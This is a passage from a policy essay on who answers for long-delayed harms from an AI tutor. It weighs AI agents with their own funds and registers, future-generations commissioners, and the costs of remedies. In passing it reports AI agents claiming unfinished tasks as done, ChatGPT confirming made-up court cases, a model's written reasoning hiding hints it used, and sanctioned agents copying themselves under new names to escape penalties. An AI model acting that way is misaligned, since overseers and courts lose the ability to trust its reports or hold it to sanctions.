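Maritime law solved a similar problem long ago. Ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or impossible to identify, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the people it harmed. This doesn't depend on the ship being conscious. Leibo and colleagues similarly treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI agent could have a duty to pay damages without having a right to vote.

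For this to work, courts must be able to find the agent, and it must have something to lose. Leibo and colleagues suggest a public register and a sum of money tied to each agent. They model the money on the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner gave a slave for doing business and that limited the owner's losses. A court could seize the fund, cancel the agent's registration, or cut off its access to computing power. A sanctioned agent might copy itself and start again under a new name, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. Leibo and colleagues therefore want the register to record which agent created which, and companies that supply the underlying models to refuse service to sanctioned agents.

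One objection is that none of this punishes the agent in any meaningful sense. Sarma argues that a system trained to maximise a score can only trade one value against another and cannot treat anything as simply forbidden. If so, a fine is just another cost to such a system. But selling a ship pays the claimants even though the ship understands nothing. The objection defeats the idea that the agent could be sorry, or could take part in the exchange of reasons that the former pupils want. It doesn't affect the case for seizing the agent's money or shutting it down.

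The agent's explanations are a more serious weakness. In an American lawsuit described by Sarma, lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and it confirmed ones that did not exist. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may be more candid, but a stored copy of the tutor could well give a plausible but false reason if asked in 2042 why it had helped a child after four seconds, so investigators would learn more by testing it.

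There might be no copy of the model to test. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This promise is useful, but the same promise from the tutor's vendor would have expired with the vendor in 2034.

Legal status for agents could also shield the people who make them from liability. If an agent with a fund of $50,000 causes $2 million of harm, and the fund is the limit of anyone's liability, the victims cannot recover the other $1.95 million from its owner or maker. Legislators could prevent this by using the agent's money only as a first source of payment and keeping owners and makers fully liable whenever someone can find them. With that condition, the proposal is reasonable for agents that have no owner. It would not have helped the former pupils,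 because their tutor had an ordinary owner during the years when it did the harm.

### Commissioners for people who cannot yet ask

In 2027, there was no one to question the vendor on behalf of the daughter who would be born in 2045. Wales has an official who might have done this. A 2015 act requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and it created a Future Generations Commissioner with a seven-year term. The commissioner can review a public body's conduct and make recommendations. The body must publish its response and give reasons if it decides not to follow a recommendation.

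The best-known test concerned a planned motorway around Newport, which the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed. The Welsh government cancelled the motorway in 2019. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost, and said he would have rejected the scheme for its environmental damage even if the money had been available. Howe's arguments may have helped, but many other people made the same arguments. The act has had less effect in court. When campaigners relied on it to challenge the closure of a school, a judge held that it set broad aims for public bodies and gave individuals nothing to enforce.

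Similar offices have not lasted long. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, and a new constitution reduced the post to that of a deputy in 2012. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that new institutions are hard to change once governments have set them up, which is a good reason to give them the right powers at the start. But the Israeli and Hungarian cases suggest that governments can quite easily get rid of a small one that becomes a nuisance.

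A commissioner could have asked in 2027 who would check on the pupils 15 years later. She would have been acting as a forum, which still needs someone who can answer its questions.

### Paying, explaining and repairing

A 22-year-old who cannot study alone might receive $500, an explanation of why the tutor was built as it was, or a course that teaches her to study. Most of the proposals provide only one of these.

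| Proposal | Pays | Explains | Repairs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Only if the policy requires a report | No | As long as the policy wording allows |
| Industry pool or levy | Yes | No | Only if its rules let it fund services | Until the money or the members run out |
| Archive held by a third party | No | Yes, if it includes reasons | No | As long as someone funds it |
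| Long-term study | No | What happened, but not why | Can prevent further harm | Until the last round of tests |
| Expiry date and named owner | If the owner has money | While the owner exists | Can prevent further harm | Until the next renewal |
| Agent with its own assets | Up to the size of its fund | Unreliably | No | Until someone shuts it down |
| Commissioner | No | Can ask others to | No | Until a government abolishes the post |

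For the tutor, the best arrangement would probably build on the regulator, the strongest surviving candidate. The regulator lacks a file that survives and the power to put anything right. A law could have required it to answer for approved products for 25 years and given it access to an archive, the results of a long-term study, and a fund for repair. The archive should belong to a separate body, since the archive would also contain evidence about the regulator's conduct.

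The costs that follow are based on invented but plausible figures. An archive with $100,000 in setup costs and $50,000 a year in staff costs would come to $1.35 million over 25 years. The study adds $4 million. If a quarter of the former pupils took a $1,000 course in 2042, the courses would cost $50 million, or about $28 million set aside in 2027 at 4 per cent interest. Most products will never need such courses. If one in ten does, and all vendors pay into a common fund, the tutor's share is $2.8 million. A small share of the regulator's staff, at $15,000 a year, adds $375,000. The total is about $8.5 million, or a little over $40 per pupil. A vendor charging $30 per pupil a year for seven years would have to give up about a fifth of its revenue or raise its prices.

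These requirements would keep some small vendors from ever launching, and some children would learn to read later than they could have. A legislature could reasonably require the archive for every product, at about $7 per pupil, and require the study and the levy only for products that reach, say, 50,000 children. It would then miss harms like that of the forty programs, which had only about 5,000 users each, unless the ministry paid for a joint study.

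With the full arrangement, the regulator meets all five conditions until 2052, ten years after the discovery. In the original case, no single party could give a full answer after 2037, when the regulator's file disappeared. Step 4 is then false for the former pupils. They could read the designer's reasons, question the body that accepted those reasons, and take a course, but they still could not hear the vendor admit that it should have tested something else.

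The daughter would be less fortunate, because the duty to answer would have ended 13 years before she asks her question in 2065, and the archive may have destroyed the file by then. Keeping the logs, at least, would have cost only about $1,000 a year.
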